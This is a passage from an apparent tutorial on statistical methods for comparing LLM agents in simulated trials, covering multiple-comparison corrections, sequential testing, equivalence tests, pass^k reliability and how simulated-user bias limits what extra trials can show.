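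*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested these corrections on data with planted effects. Holm's method gave almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its findings were false, so it is better suited to finding leads to follow up than to supporting a final claim that one agent is better. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how software interfaces affect agents, uses Holm's method for its seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for secondary ones.

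Corrections reduce power, and in very small experiments they can make a significant result impossible. Zhang and colleagues compared two scaffolds for one model in six matched scenarios of the game Splendor. The same scaffold did better in all six, which has a two-sided probability of 2/2⁶, or 0.031, if the scaffolds are equally good. After a Bonferroni correction for four such comparisons, the p-value was 0.125, and Zhang and colleagues treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment. No outcome could have been significant after the correction, because 0.031 is the smallest p-value this test can give with six scenarios. With eight scenarios, the smallest is 0.008, or 0.03 after correction.

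### Adding trials until the result is significant

Suppose the developer tests the agents after 10 trials each, then after 20, 30, 40 and 50, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the agents are equally good, she will declare a difference about 14% of the time. With ten equally spaced tests, the rate is about 19%, and if she keeps adding trials and testing indefinitely, she will eventually get a significant result. This happens because the p-value rises and falls as trials come in, and she stops the first time it drops below 0.05, even if later trials would have raised it again.

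Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend Pocock's method, which uses the same stricter cut-off at every look. For five looks, the cut-off is about 0.016. If the shop agents' means and standard deviations stayed the same, the p-values would be 0.12 after 10 trials each, 0.027 after 20 and 0.007 after 30, so the developer would stop at 30. She has to fix the maximum number of looks in advance and be willing to run about 23% more trials than a single test would need for 80% power.

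Other methods let an evaluator check the evidence after every result. They treat evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with one dollar, and if the null hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable on average. The balance then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so an evaluator can stop and reject the null hypothesis as soon as it reaches that amount, while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%.

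Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, combine this idea with a version of Holm's method to rank many models. In their simulations of ten models, ordinary t-tests with Holm's correction exceeded the 5% family-wise error rate when repeated after every benchmark run, while the new method stayed within it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new method separated 41 of 45 pairs of real models after two benchmark runs, but it still hadn't separated three closely matched models after 20. The error-rate guarantee covers only the fixed benchmark and requires independent runs. Gao and colleagues warn that using different random seeds doesn't make runs independent if they share a cache.

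*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. It argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever the stopping rule, because they depend only on the prior assumptions and the data. But a developer who stops as soon as a Bayesian interval excludes zero will still declare a difference between equal agents too often. Stopping at a chosen precision largely avoids this error for bell-shaped scores, because the interval's width is almost unrelated to which agent is ahead.

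### Reporting the best run or the best-looking outcome

Colas and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning papers average only their best runs, which favors agents whose scores vary more. Shop agent A is seven points better than B on average, but if scores are bell-shaped, the best of five trials would average about 69 for both. The best of 20 would average about 73 for A and 77 for B.

When a developer picks the best of several agents by score, that score tends to overstate the agent's true performance. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of A with 30 trials each, the highest average will be about 1.7 points above the true mean. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and applies it to leaderboards, where the top model tends to be both good and lucky. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar upward bias when evaluators tuned a system and reported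 the best version's score.

The choice of outcome or scenario has the same effect. If the developer checks five outcomes in each of four types of scenario, she has 20 comparisons. If the agents are equal and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant. If she reports only that one, readers can't correct for the other 19. The problem remains if she calculates only one p-value but chose that comparison because its gap looked large.

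The board-game study has a milder version of this problem. Zhang and colleagues noticed that one model did especially well with a particular scaffold in several games that combine spatial planning with open information. They then grouped four such games and calculated that the scaffold's advantage was 29.7 percentage points larger there than in the other six games, with a 95% interval from 11.9 to 46.9. They chose the group by a stated rule and call the comparison descriptive. But they measured the pattern in the same matches where they had noticed it, and the interval doesn't account for that. New matches in other open-information spatial games would be a fairer test.

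### A fixed plan and fresh trials

A developer can prevent most of these problems by writing down a plan before the first trial. It should name the main outcome, the scenarios, the number of trials or interim looks at the data, the test, any correction for multiple comparisons, and the rules for excluding a trial. She can still run other analyses, but she should report them separately and say how many she tried. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of memory in LLM agents, registered some of its groups of tests in advance and labels results that depend on uncorrected p-values.

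If an unplanned result looks promising, she can test it on fresh trials. Suppose A's lead on refunds was the most striking of the 20 comparisons. She would fix refunds as the only outcome, then run both agents again with enough trials to detect the smallest lead that would matter to her. A single test on the new data has the usual 5% false positive rate, however many comparisons she tried before. She shouldn't pool the old trials with the new ones, because she chose refunds based on the old ones. A claim about refunds in general would also need new refund scenarios.

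## When a significant difference is too small to matter

A difference can remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and in a second experiment on fresh trials, and still be too small to act on. Suppose two shop agents have the same standard deviations as A and B, 6 and 12, but their observed means are only half a point apart. With 30 trials per agent, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.84. With 10,000 trials per agent and the same half-point difference, it gives 0.0002. The p-value is lower only because the developer ran more trials.

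### The case against significance tests on simulations

Ecologists made this objection to simulation studies before LLM agents existed. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) argue that simulations are so easy to repeat that a modeller who chooses the number of runs effectively chooses the p-value. They also argue that it is pointless to test the null hypothesis that two versions of a model produce the same results. The modeller wrote two different programs and knows in advance that the hypothesis is false, so a non-significant result means only that there were too few runs.

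Their main example is a simulation of rocky reefs inhabited by lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Its developers, Marzloff and colleagues, wanted to know how much the results depended on the formula for the lobsters' feeding rate. They ran 8,000 simulations with each of three standard formulas and compared the results with a multivariate analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to several groups and outcomes. With 23,997 degrees of freedom, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. Marzloff and colleagues attributed the low p-value to the sample size, compared the results by eye, and concluded that the formula had little effect. Their test statistic is consistent with that conclusion, since in an ordinary analysis of variance with the same degrees of freedom, it would mean that the choice of formula explained about 0.6% of the variation.

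White and colleagues agree that that p-value should be ignored, but they object to judging by eye. They would have decided how large a change counts as ecologically important before measuring it.

*Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests* (Troitzsch, 2014) reached a similar conclusion about social science simulations, and added that the distribution of outcomes matters much more than a test of their means. A second chapter by Troitzsch, *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, notes that distributions far from a bell curve are especially common in nonlinear models. Simulated businesses run by LLM agents can have such distributions too, and a difference in means doesn't show whether the agent with the higher mean earns slightly more in every run or collapses less often.

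### How far the argument applies to LLM agents

Trials of LLM agents can be expensive. The 120 benchmark runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million per run. Few developers can repeat such a benchmark thousands of times. With ten runs per agent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap is significant only if it is at least 1.4 points. White and colleagues accept that when replication is costly, a significant effect is likely to be large enough to matter.

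This is only a partial defence. Small experiments exaggerate the differences they detect, so the true gap may be well below 1.4 points. The defence also depends on the price of a trial. A small model working through a short shop scenario may cost less than a cent per trial, which would make 10,000 trials affordable.

White and colleagues are right that two different agents almost never have exactly the same true mean, but a developer still needs to know which agent is better, and a significance test helps to establish that. In an ecological model, the link between a parameter and the outcome may be understood in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict from the wording of a new prompt whether it will raise or lower an agent's score. If the test's assumptions hold and the cut-off is 0.05, the probability of a significant result in favor of the worse agent is at most 2.5%.

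A test also guards against mistaking random variation for an advantage. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 with one scaffold solved 63.5% of tasks at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0. The 0.3-point gap is about half its standard error, so it gives no reason to prefer either setting. Reporting effect sizes without p-values works for 24,000 simulations because their uncertainty is negligible. With ten runs per agent, an effect size needs a confidence interval, which also shows whether the difference is significant.

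The argument also tacitly assumes that a modeller can easily enlarge the sample. *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples* (Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig, Winter Simulation Conference, 2018) calls the argument's reasoning about sample size "mathematically impeccable" but disputes this assumption. Extra runs produce more numbers, but not necessarily more evidence about the world.

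To illustrate this, they drew two samples of 50 values from the same bell curve and fitted a simple model to each. The two models differed slightly because the samples did. When each model generated 50 new values, a test found no significant difference between them. When each generated 500, the test found a significant difference, even though both models represented the same process. Reporting an effect size instead of a p-value wouldn't have fixed this, because it would also describe a difference between the models.

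Hofmann and colleagues still see a use for significance tests on very large simulated samples. A program that generates random numbers follows a fixed rule, so the null hypothesis that its output is truly random is false. Testers nevertheless check such programs on samples of up to 100 million numbers. They treat p-values as low as 10⁻⁴ as inconclusive and reject a generator only at around 10⁻⁸. These tests are useful because even a tiny departure from randomness can matter, whereas a difference of half a point in the shop probably doesn't.

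The warning by White and colleagues therefore applies to LLM agents. A p-value can't show that a difference matters, and when it is easy to run many trials, almost any difference will become significant. Their advice to abandon significance tests is less convincing for agents, because many experiments are small and the direction of the difference is usually unknown. Their suggestion to set a threshold beforehand is useful for experiments of any size.

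### Comparing the whole interval with a threshold

The smallest difference that matters is the smallest one that would change a developer's decision. Suppose one point of average score is worth about $100 a month to the shop, and switching agents costs $200 a month when spread over the time the developer expects to use the new one. The new agent then has to score at least 2 points higher to be worth the switch.

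When money is a poor measure, the threshold can be the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with lower back pain mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line. It takes a difference of 9 millimetres for them to describe themselves as "slightly better" rather than "equal". A shop developer could ask customers to compare pairs of conversations and find out how far apart the scores must be for customers to notice a difference.

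She should set the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise she could choose one that the preferred agent happens to pass. She then compares the threshold with the whole confidence interval, not just the observed difference. The table shows four comparisons with a threshold of 2 points. The first is the original comparison of A and B. In the other three, she compares A with a modified version of itself, and both versions have a standard deviation of 6.

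| Comparison | Trials per agent | Observed lead | P-value | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | 7.0 | 0.007 | 2.1 to 11.9 | 2.9 to 11.1 | Clearly useful |
| A with a new prompt over A | 400 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Real but trivial |
| A with a new search tool over A | 400 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.0 | Practically equivalent |
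| A with a new model over A | 30 | 1.0 | 0.52 | −2.1 to 4.1 | −1.6 to 3.6 | Undecided |

Agent A's lead over B is useful because its whole 95% interval lies above 2 points, though only just. The new prompt probably raises the score, but by too little to be useful. The new search tool makes no practical difference. The new model might be anywhere from 2 points worse to 4 points better, so the developer needs more trials.

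The new prompt and the new model have the same observed lead of one point, but the conclusions differ because one comparison used many more trials. The p-values for the search tool and the new model are almost equal, but only the search tool's interval excludes a difference of 2 points in either direction.

A significant result can also leave open whether the difference is large enough to matter. With 16 trials per agent, A's lead over B had a p-value of 0.049 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 14 points. The interval excludes zero but includes a lead of one point, which would be too small to justify replacing B.

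*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) gives formal rules for such comparisons. One option is superior to the other if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above the threshold, inferior if it lies below the negative of the threshold, and practically equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies between those two values. Any other result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test then shows which equivalent results are real but trivial differences.

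In their main example, some branches of a company tell clients that the medium-priced package is the most popular. This might persuade clients who would have bought the small package to spend more, or those who would have bought the large one to spend less, so sales could rise or fall. The company decides that a change of less than $10,000 a month per branch doesn't matter. It will require the tactic if sales clearly rise by more than that, ban it if they clearly fall by more than that, and let branches choose if the change is clearly smaller. If the result is inconclusive, it will keep collecting data, but it would then need a sequential method to keep the error rates at their stated levels while testing repeatedly.

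### Two one-sided tests for equivalence

A non-significant result can come from a tiny difference or from too few trials. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) notes that researchers often treat such a result as evidence of no effect. An experiment can't prove that a difference is exactly zero, but it can provide evidence that the difference is smaller than a threshold Δ.

The standard method uses two one-sided t-tests:

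$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) + \Delta}{\text{SE}} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) - \Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference. The null hypothesis of the lower test is that the new version is worse by Δ or more, and that of the upper test is that it is better by Δ or more. The developer can claim equivalence only if she rejects both.

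For the new search tool, the standard error is 0.42 points. The lower test gives (0.3 + 2)/0.42 = 5.4, and the upper test gives (0.3 − 2)/0.42 = −4.0. Both are well beyond the 5% cut-offs of about 1.65 and −1.65. For the new model, the standard error is 1.55 points. The lower test gives 1.9, so she can reject a loss of 2 points or more. The upper test gives only −0.65, so a gain of 2 points or more remains possible.

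The developer doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If the new version is truly 2 points better, she can wrongly claim equivalence only if the upper test falsely rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the thresholds. Claims of superiority or inferiority use the 95% interval because, when the direction is unknown, she could wrongly declare either agent better, and the 5% error rate is split equally between these two errors.

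The conclusion depends on the threshold. If the shop developer set it at 12 points, even A and B would count as equivalent, because the 90% interval for A's lead runs from 2.9 to 11.1. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* therefore advises researchers to state the threshold whenever they report equivalence. Researchers who are unsure of the right threshold can repeat the test with others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested 28 pairs of models for equivalence with a threshold of 5 percentage points, set in advance, and repeated the tests with thresholds of 3 and 7.

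Claims of equivalence are common for compressed language models, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims in method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a numerical threshold set beforehand.

Singh also compared two compression methods on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and repeated the comparison with five different samples of the data used to tune the compression. Accuracy differed by only 0.58 points on average, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only with the first method and 8.5% only with the second. Singh also surveyed published results and found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original. In 128 of them, the two models succeeded on different problems. Two models with equivalent averages may therefore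 not be interchangeable for a particular task.

Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points at this rate of disagreement takes 2,730 problems, assuming no true difference and 80% power. But the formula gives an 80% chance of passing each of the two tests, and the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,780 problems.

### Why thresholds should use raw units

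Researchers often report a difference as a standardized effect, measured in standard deviations. A's seven-point lead, for example, is 0.74 standard deviations. Standardized effects help with planning how many trials to run, but they are a poor measure of practical value because the same seven-point lead gives a smaller effect when the scores are more spread out.

Suppose the developer replaces the varied simulated customers with calm ones who always make clear requests. If this halves both standard deviations, to 3 and 6, and leaves the seven-point gap unchanged, the standardized effect doubles to 1.48. If more varied customers doubled the original standard deviations instead, the effect would fall to 0.37. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The calm customers would therefore turn a medium effect into a large one, even though the lead would still be worth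 $700 a month.

Real simulators may well have this problem. Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that LLMs often give less varied responses than people do, which can increase statistical power and inflate standardized effects. Lin cites research in which a power calculation based on LLM responses greatly underestimated the number of observations needed.

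The standardized effect also depends on what counts as one score. Suppose a coding agent solves about 35% of 500 tasks, and a new version solves 2 percentage points more. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail trial is about 48 points, so the gain is 0.04 standard deviations. If each score is instead the result of a whole benchmark run, and those scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same gain is 1.3 standard deviations.

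Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, prefers raw differences with confidence intervals for most purposes, because unreliable measurements, restricted samples and study design all distort standardized effects. Lakens points out in his chapter that a threshold expressed in standard deviations also varies by chance from one experiment to the next, because researchers have to convert it to raw units with the observed standard deviation.

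Reporting a difference in raw units only helps if the units mean something. A seven-point lead on an arbitrary 100-point scale is hard to interpret until the developer links it to refunds avoided, hours of staff time or the share of customers served correctly.

### Equal success rates with different reliability

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they complete the same task. The metric pass^k measures this consistency as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If p is the success rate on one task, pass^k for that task is p to the power k.

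The table shows three agents that each succeed in 80% of their trials overall.

| Success rate on individual tasks | One attempt | All of 3 attempts | All of 5 attempts | All of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 61% | 54% | 50% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

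These agents all have the same mean success rate of 80%, so a test of means would find no true difference between them, however many trials it used. But they would behave very differently in a shop that handles the same kinds of request every day. If an agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, the developer can send the failing tasks to a person, but she can't do this with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, because she can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

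The difference matters only when tasks recur. If five customers each bring one randomly chosen task, all three agents have the same chance of succeeding on all five, 0.8⁵ or 33%.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured pass^5 for coding agents. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt with one scaffold, and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% with another scaffold, and its pass^5 was 49.1%. Raising the average success rates to the fifth power gives only 0.5% and 10%. The measured values are much higher because both agents succeed nearly every time on some tasks and rarely on others. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu recommend calculating pass^k for each task and then averaging.

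An evaluator also has to allow for the limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of N attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 56/252, or 22%. Simply calculating 0.8⁵ gives 33%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

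They also compared pass^k with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training a model on business tasks clearly raised its average success rate but barely changed its pass@20. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without greatly increasing the number it could solve at all. That consistency is valuable if each task gets only one attempt. If the model can retry many times and a program can check the answers, the original model may be nearly as useful.

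### When the agent with the higher mean is the worse choice

The 2-point threshold assumed that A and B cost the same to run. A's lead is worth about $700 a month, with a 95% interval from roughly $210 to $1,190. If A's longer conversations cost $900 a month more than B's, choosing A would lose the shop an estimated $200 a month, not counting the cost of replacing B. A's score is still significantly higher, with a p-value of 0.007, but the test didn't account for costs. The developer could instead compare the agents on the net value of each trial.

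Rare severe failures can matter even more. Suppose the shop serves 1,000 customers a month, and A sends a refund to the wrong account in one conversation in a thousand, costing the shop $5,000 each time. B never does this. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, about seven times the value of A's lead. Yet even if each such conversation scores 0, these failures lower A's mean score by only about 0.06 points.

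The original experiment would probably miss the problem. In 30 trials, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 3%, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 trials. If all 30 trials have no severe failures, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Milletarì and Kundu say that statistics on success rates can't replace an evaluation of how severe the failures are. The shop developer could write scenarios designed to provoke wrong refunds, or require a person to approve any refund above a set amount.

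## Why more simulated trials do not remove simulator error

The shop developer's estimates of A's lead and its dollar value all come from simulated customers. If those customers never lose patience, both agents may score higher in the simulator than in the real shop, and the agent that asks more questions may gain more. Running more trials would make the estimates of these inflated scores more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the inflation.

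### The bias in a simulated difference

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the two agents' simulator errors, where a positive error means that the simulator's scores are too high. Then

$$\text{simulated difference} = \text{real difference} + b, \qquad b = e_A - e_B$$

Suppose A's true average is 54 and B's is 50, and the simulator adds 8 points to A's score and 5 to B's, which gives the usual 62 and 55. The simulated difference is 7 points, which is the real difference of 4 plus a b of 3. If the simulator added 8 points to both, the errors would cancel and the simulated difference would be correct, though both scores would be too high. Smaller errors can distort the difference more when they have opposite signs. For example, adding 2 points to A's score and subtracting 2 from B's gives a b of 4.

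The table shows the effect of adding trials when b = 3, using the normal approximation and the usual standard deviations of 6 and 12.

| Trials per agent | Standard error of the gap | Typical error in estimating the real difference | Share of 95% intervals that contain the real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 89% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 77% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | Almost none |

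On average, the interval is centred on 7 instead of 4. With 10 trials per agent, it extends about 8 points to each side, so it usually still includes 4. With 1,000 trials, it runs from about 6.2 to 7.8 and does not include 4.

More trials reduce the estimate's typical error from 5.2 points to 3.0, but no number of trials can bring it below 3. The interval narrows faster than the error falls, so it increasingly understates how far off the estimate is.

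More trials also make false positives more common. If the agents were equally good in real use and b were 3, the developer would find a significant difference in 11% of experiments with 10 trials per agent, 23% with 30, 61% with 100 and almost all with 1,000. A stricter cut-off wouldn't prevent this, because a typical p-value with 1,000 trials would be about 10⁻¹².

### When a ranking carries over

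The agent that does better in the simulator is also better in real use if b favours the really better agent or is smaller than the real difference. If B were really 2 points better but b favoured A by 3 points, A would lead by 1 point in the simulator, and a large enough experiment would find that lead significant.

The developer can therefore work out how large b would have to be to change her decision. With 1,000 trials per agent, the lower end of the interval is 6.2 points. A's real lead could be below her 2-point threshold if the simulator inflated it by more than 4.2 points, and could be zero if the simulator inflated it by more than 6.2. Whether an error that large is plausible depends on how the agents differ. Simulator errors are probably similar for two versions of A that differ by one line in the prompt, but may not be for an agent that asks many questions and one that acts immediately.

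A simulated user can also favour an agent by missing its failures. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the logo and banner. Another wrote only prompts for the user to paste into an image generator, but the same simulated user called both results "perfect".

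Such a bias is hard to find by checking whether simulated users seem realistic. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues told the simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks. None of four earlier sets of tests for user simulators detected the bias, but comparing the simulated ranking with one derived from real users did.

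They also used six simulators to rank nine agents, and compared the results with a ranking based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The simulator with the most accurate ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, so it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator that best matched real users' overall behaviour got only about 26 pairs right.

### Simulators built from limited data

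Operations researchers have studied a related problem, called input uncertainty, since at least the 1990s. A simulation of a queue, for example, draws arrival and service times from distributions the modeller has estimated from records. If there are few records, the estimates will be somewhat wrong, and the error will affect every run. Lam and Qian (2017) note in *Optimization-based Quantification of Simulation Input Uncertainty via Empirical Likelihood* that the true answer stays unknown however many times the modeller runs the simulation.

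Chen, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band*, give the standard breakdown of the variance for R runs:

$$\text{Var}(\text{estimate}) = \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{R} + \text{input variance}$$

The input variance measures how much the simulation's true average would vary if the modeller had collected different sets of records of the same size. R divides only the first term, so running more simulated trials does not reduce the input variance. A 95% interval that accounts for both sources of variance extends 1.96 times the square root of the sum on each side of the estimate.

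In the shop example, suppose the developer uses the records of 20 real customers, six of whom wanted a refund, to set the share of refund requests. Agent A leads by 21 points on refunds and by 1 point on everything else, so its average lead is 1 + 20p, where p is the share of refunds. At 30% refunds, the lead is the usual 7 points. But a share estimated from 20 records has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which adds 4.2 to the squared standard error of the lead.

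The squared standard error is 6.0 + 4.2 with 30 trials per agent and 0.18 + 4.2 with 1,000, where the first term comes from the trials and the second from the customer records used as input. With 1,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 11.1 points, whereas the first term alone would give 6.2 to 7.8. More trials would barely narrow the interval further, but using 200 customer records instead of 20 would cut the second term to 0.42.

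The input variance is harder to calculate for more complicated simulations, so modellers often use a bootstrap. Barton, Lam and Song (2018) describe this as resampling the input data, running the simulation, and summarizing the spread of the outputs. The developer would draw 20 records with replacement from her 20, set the refund share to match, run both agents again and note A's lead. One draw might contain four refunds and give a lead of about 5 points, while another might contain nine and give about 10. If she repeated this a few thousand times, with enough trials each time to make simulation noise negligible, the middle 95% of the leads would run from 3 to 11 points.

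That would take an enormous number of trials. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, reduce the number by running the simulation at a limited number of input settings and fitting a formula that predicts the average output at other settings. In the shop, 1 + 20p is such a formula, so the developer can calculate the lead for each resample without new trials.

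Part of the error cancels when two agents face the same estimated inputs, as it does with paired trials. For example, if refunds lowered both agents' scores by the same amount, the refund share wouldn't affect A's lead. *Input–Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation* uses this cancellation to narrow the intervals for differences between systems.

An uncertain input may also change which agent is better. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* (Kim, Kim and Song, 2022) finds the best option at each plausible value of the input. For each option, it then adds up the probabilities of the values at which that option is best. In the shop, A leads at every refund share, so this input can't reverse the ranking. If A trailed by 5 points on everything except refunds, it would be better overall only when refunds made up more than 19% of requests. The refund share exceeds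 19% in about 89% of resamples of the 20 records.

All of these methods assume that the simulator would be accurate if its inputs were accurate. Xie and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't consider errors in how a model simplifies reality. If the simulated customers never lose patience, they will be just as patient in every resample, so the bootstrap interval won't account for that error, and collecting more refund records won't reduce it.

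An LLM that plays a customer fits this framework poorly. Its behaviour comes from training data that the developer can't see, and resampling that data would mean retraining the LLM each time.

### How many people a simulated population is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, revised in June 2026, avoid this problem by comparing an LLM's answers with people's answers to similar questions. Their method is for surveys. A school, for example, might want to know what share of its students would answer a new test question correctly, and ask an LLM to play k students. If k is small, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. If k is large, the interval closes in on the LLM's average and misses the students'. They choose k as follows:

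1. Collect a set of similar questions that real people have already answered.
2. Have the LLM generate many answers to each question.
3. For every k, calculate an interval for each question from the first k simulated answers, and widen it by a fixed factor.
4. Count how often the interval misses the average of the real answers.
5. Choose the largest k for which the miss rate is at most half the target, and was also at most half the target for every smaller k. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5%.

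Step 3 has to widen the interval because an ordinary interval centred on a biased average contains the true value less than 95% of the time at any sample size. In the shop example, coverage had already fallen to 89% with 10 trials per agent.

The limit is half the target because the real answers are also a sample, and their average is about equally likely to fall above or below the true value. When an interval misses the true value, it therefore also misses that average at least about half the time, so the true miss rate can be up to about twice the observed one.

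For a new question, the surveyor generates k simulated answers and calculates the interval in the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the average of the real answers is equally likely to be too high or too low, this interval contains the true value with probability at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sqrt{2/m}$$

where α is the target miss rate and m is the number of questions used to choose k. The guarantee holds for any LLM, however poor, because a poor one simply gets a small k and a wide interval. But the new question must come from the same population as the old ones, and the probability is an average over questions, so the method can still do badly on a particular kind of question.

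The chosen k also measures how well the LLM represents people. Huang and colleagues compare the LLM to a call centre staffed by a hidden group of real people, with a random member answering each query. Unlimited calls would give the group's exact average, but no more information about the wider population than the group itself provides. For yes-or-no questions, they show that k divided by the square of the widening factor approximates the size of the group.

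Suppose people say yes 40% of the time, the LLM says yes 60% of the time, and the gap is this large on most questions. By the formula, the LLM is as informative as a survey of about 23 people. If 60% of 23 people surveyed said yes, the 95% interval would extend about 20 points to each side, just far enough to reach 40%.

They tested eight LLMs, the newest being GPT-5 mini, on one dataset of 385 opinion questions from surveys of the US public and another of 412 mathematics questions from an online learning platform. In each of 100 random splits, they chose k on three fifths of the questions and checked the intervals on the rest. The estimated miss rates were close to or below the targets, which ranged from 5% to 20%. The theorem's guarantee is weaker. With 231 questions and a 5% target, it only limits the miss rate to about 14%.

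On the opinion questions, GPT-4o did best, and its simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On the mathematics questions, every model's answers were about as informative as those of 20 students or fewer. A surveyor who generated 10,000 answers with one of these models and used the ordinary formula would report a confidence interval many times too narrow.

The method doesn't transfer easily to agents. A survey respondent answers one question, whereas a simulated customer reacts to what the agent does over many turns. The shop developer would also need past comparisons for which she knew both the simulated and the real difference. With 20 of them, the theorem would guarantee only about 63% coverage for a 95% target. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how the gap between simulated and real results varies across scenarios,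 but it doesn't yet cover simulators in which each step depends on earlier ones.

### Using several simulators

A developer without real results can at least check how much her conclusion depends on one simulator by trying others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the simulated customer, as Jain and Sandhu did. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four LLMs simulated the customer, though each figure averages only three runs.

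A comparison between two agents depends on how much the gap between them varies across simulators. Suppose the shop developer runs both agents with five different simulated customers, using enough trials to make the noise within each simulator small. Agent A leads by 7, 1, 4, 9 and 4 points. If she pooled all the trials, she would get a very narrow interval around 5 points. If she treats each simulator as one observation, the five leads have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8. More trials with the same five simulators would hardly narrow this wider interval.

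This interval describes the average lead across simulators of the same kind. It also describes the real lead only if the simulators' errors average out to about zero. That is a strong assumption, because LLMs learn from similar data and may share the same faults. For example, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

Agreement between simulators doesn't rule out simulator error either. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants that offer help without being asked, using three different LLMs to simulate the user. The simulated users accepted 49.5% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's suggestions when Claude played the user, and about 80% when either of the other two LLMs did. The assistants' ranking was the same with all three LLMs, but real users could still rank the assistants differently.

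### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A small set of real trials can measure the simulator's bias directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. In the shop, each measurement is A's lead over B in one scenario with real customers, and the matching prediction is A's lead in the simulated version of that scenario.

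The developer runs n scenarios both ways and N more in the simulator alone. If $y$ is the real lead in a scenario and $f$ is the simulated one, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

The second term estimates −b. If A leads by 7 points in the simulator-only scenarios, and its simulated lead is 3 points larger than its real lead in the matched ones, the corrected estimate is 4. Its variance is

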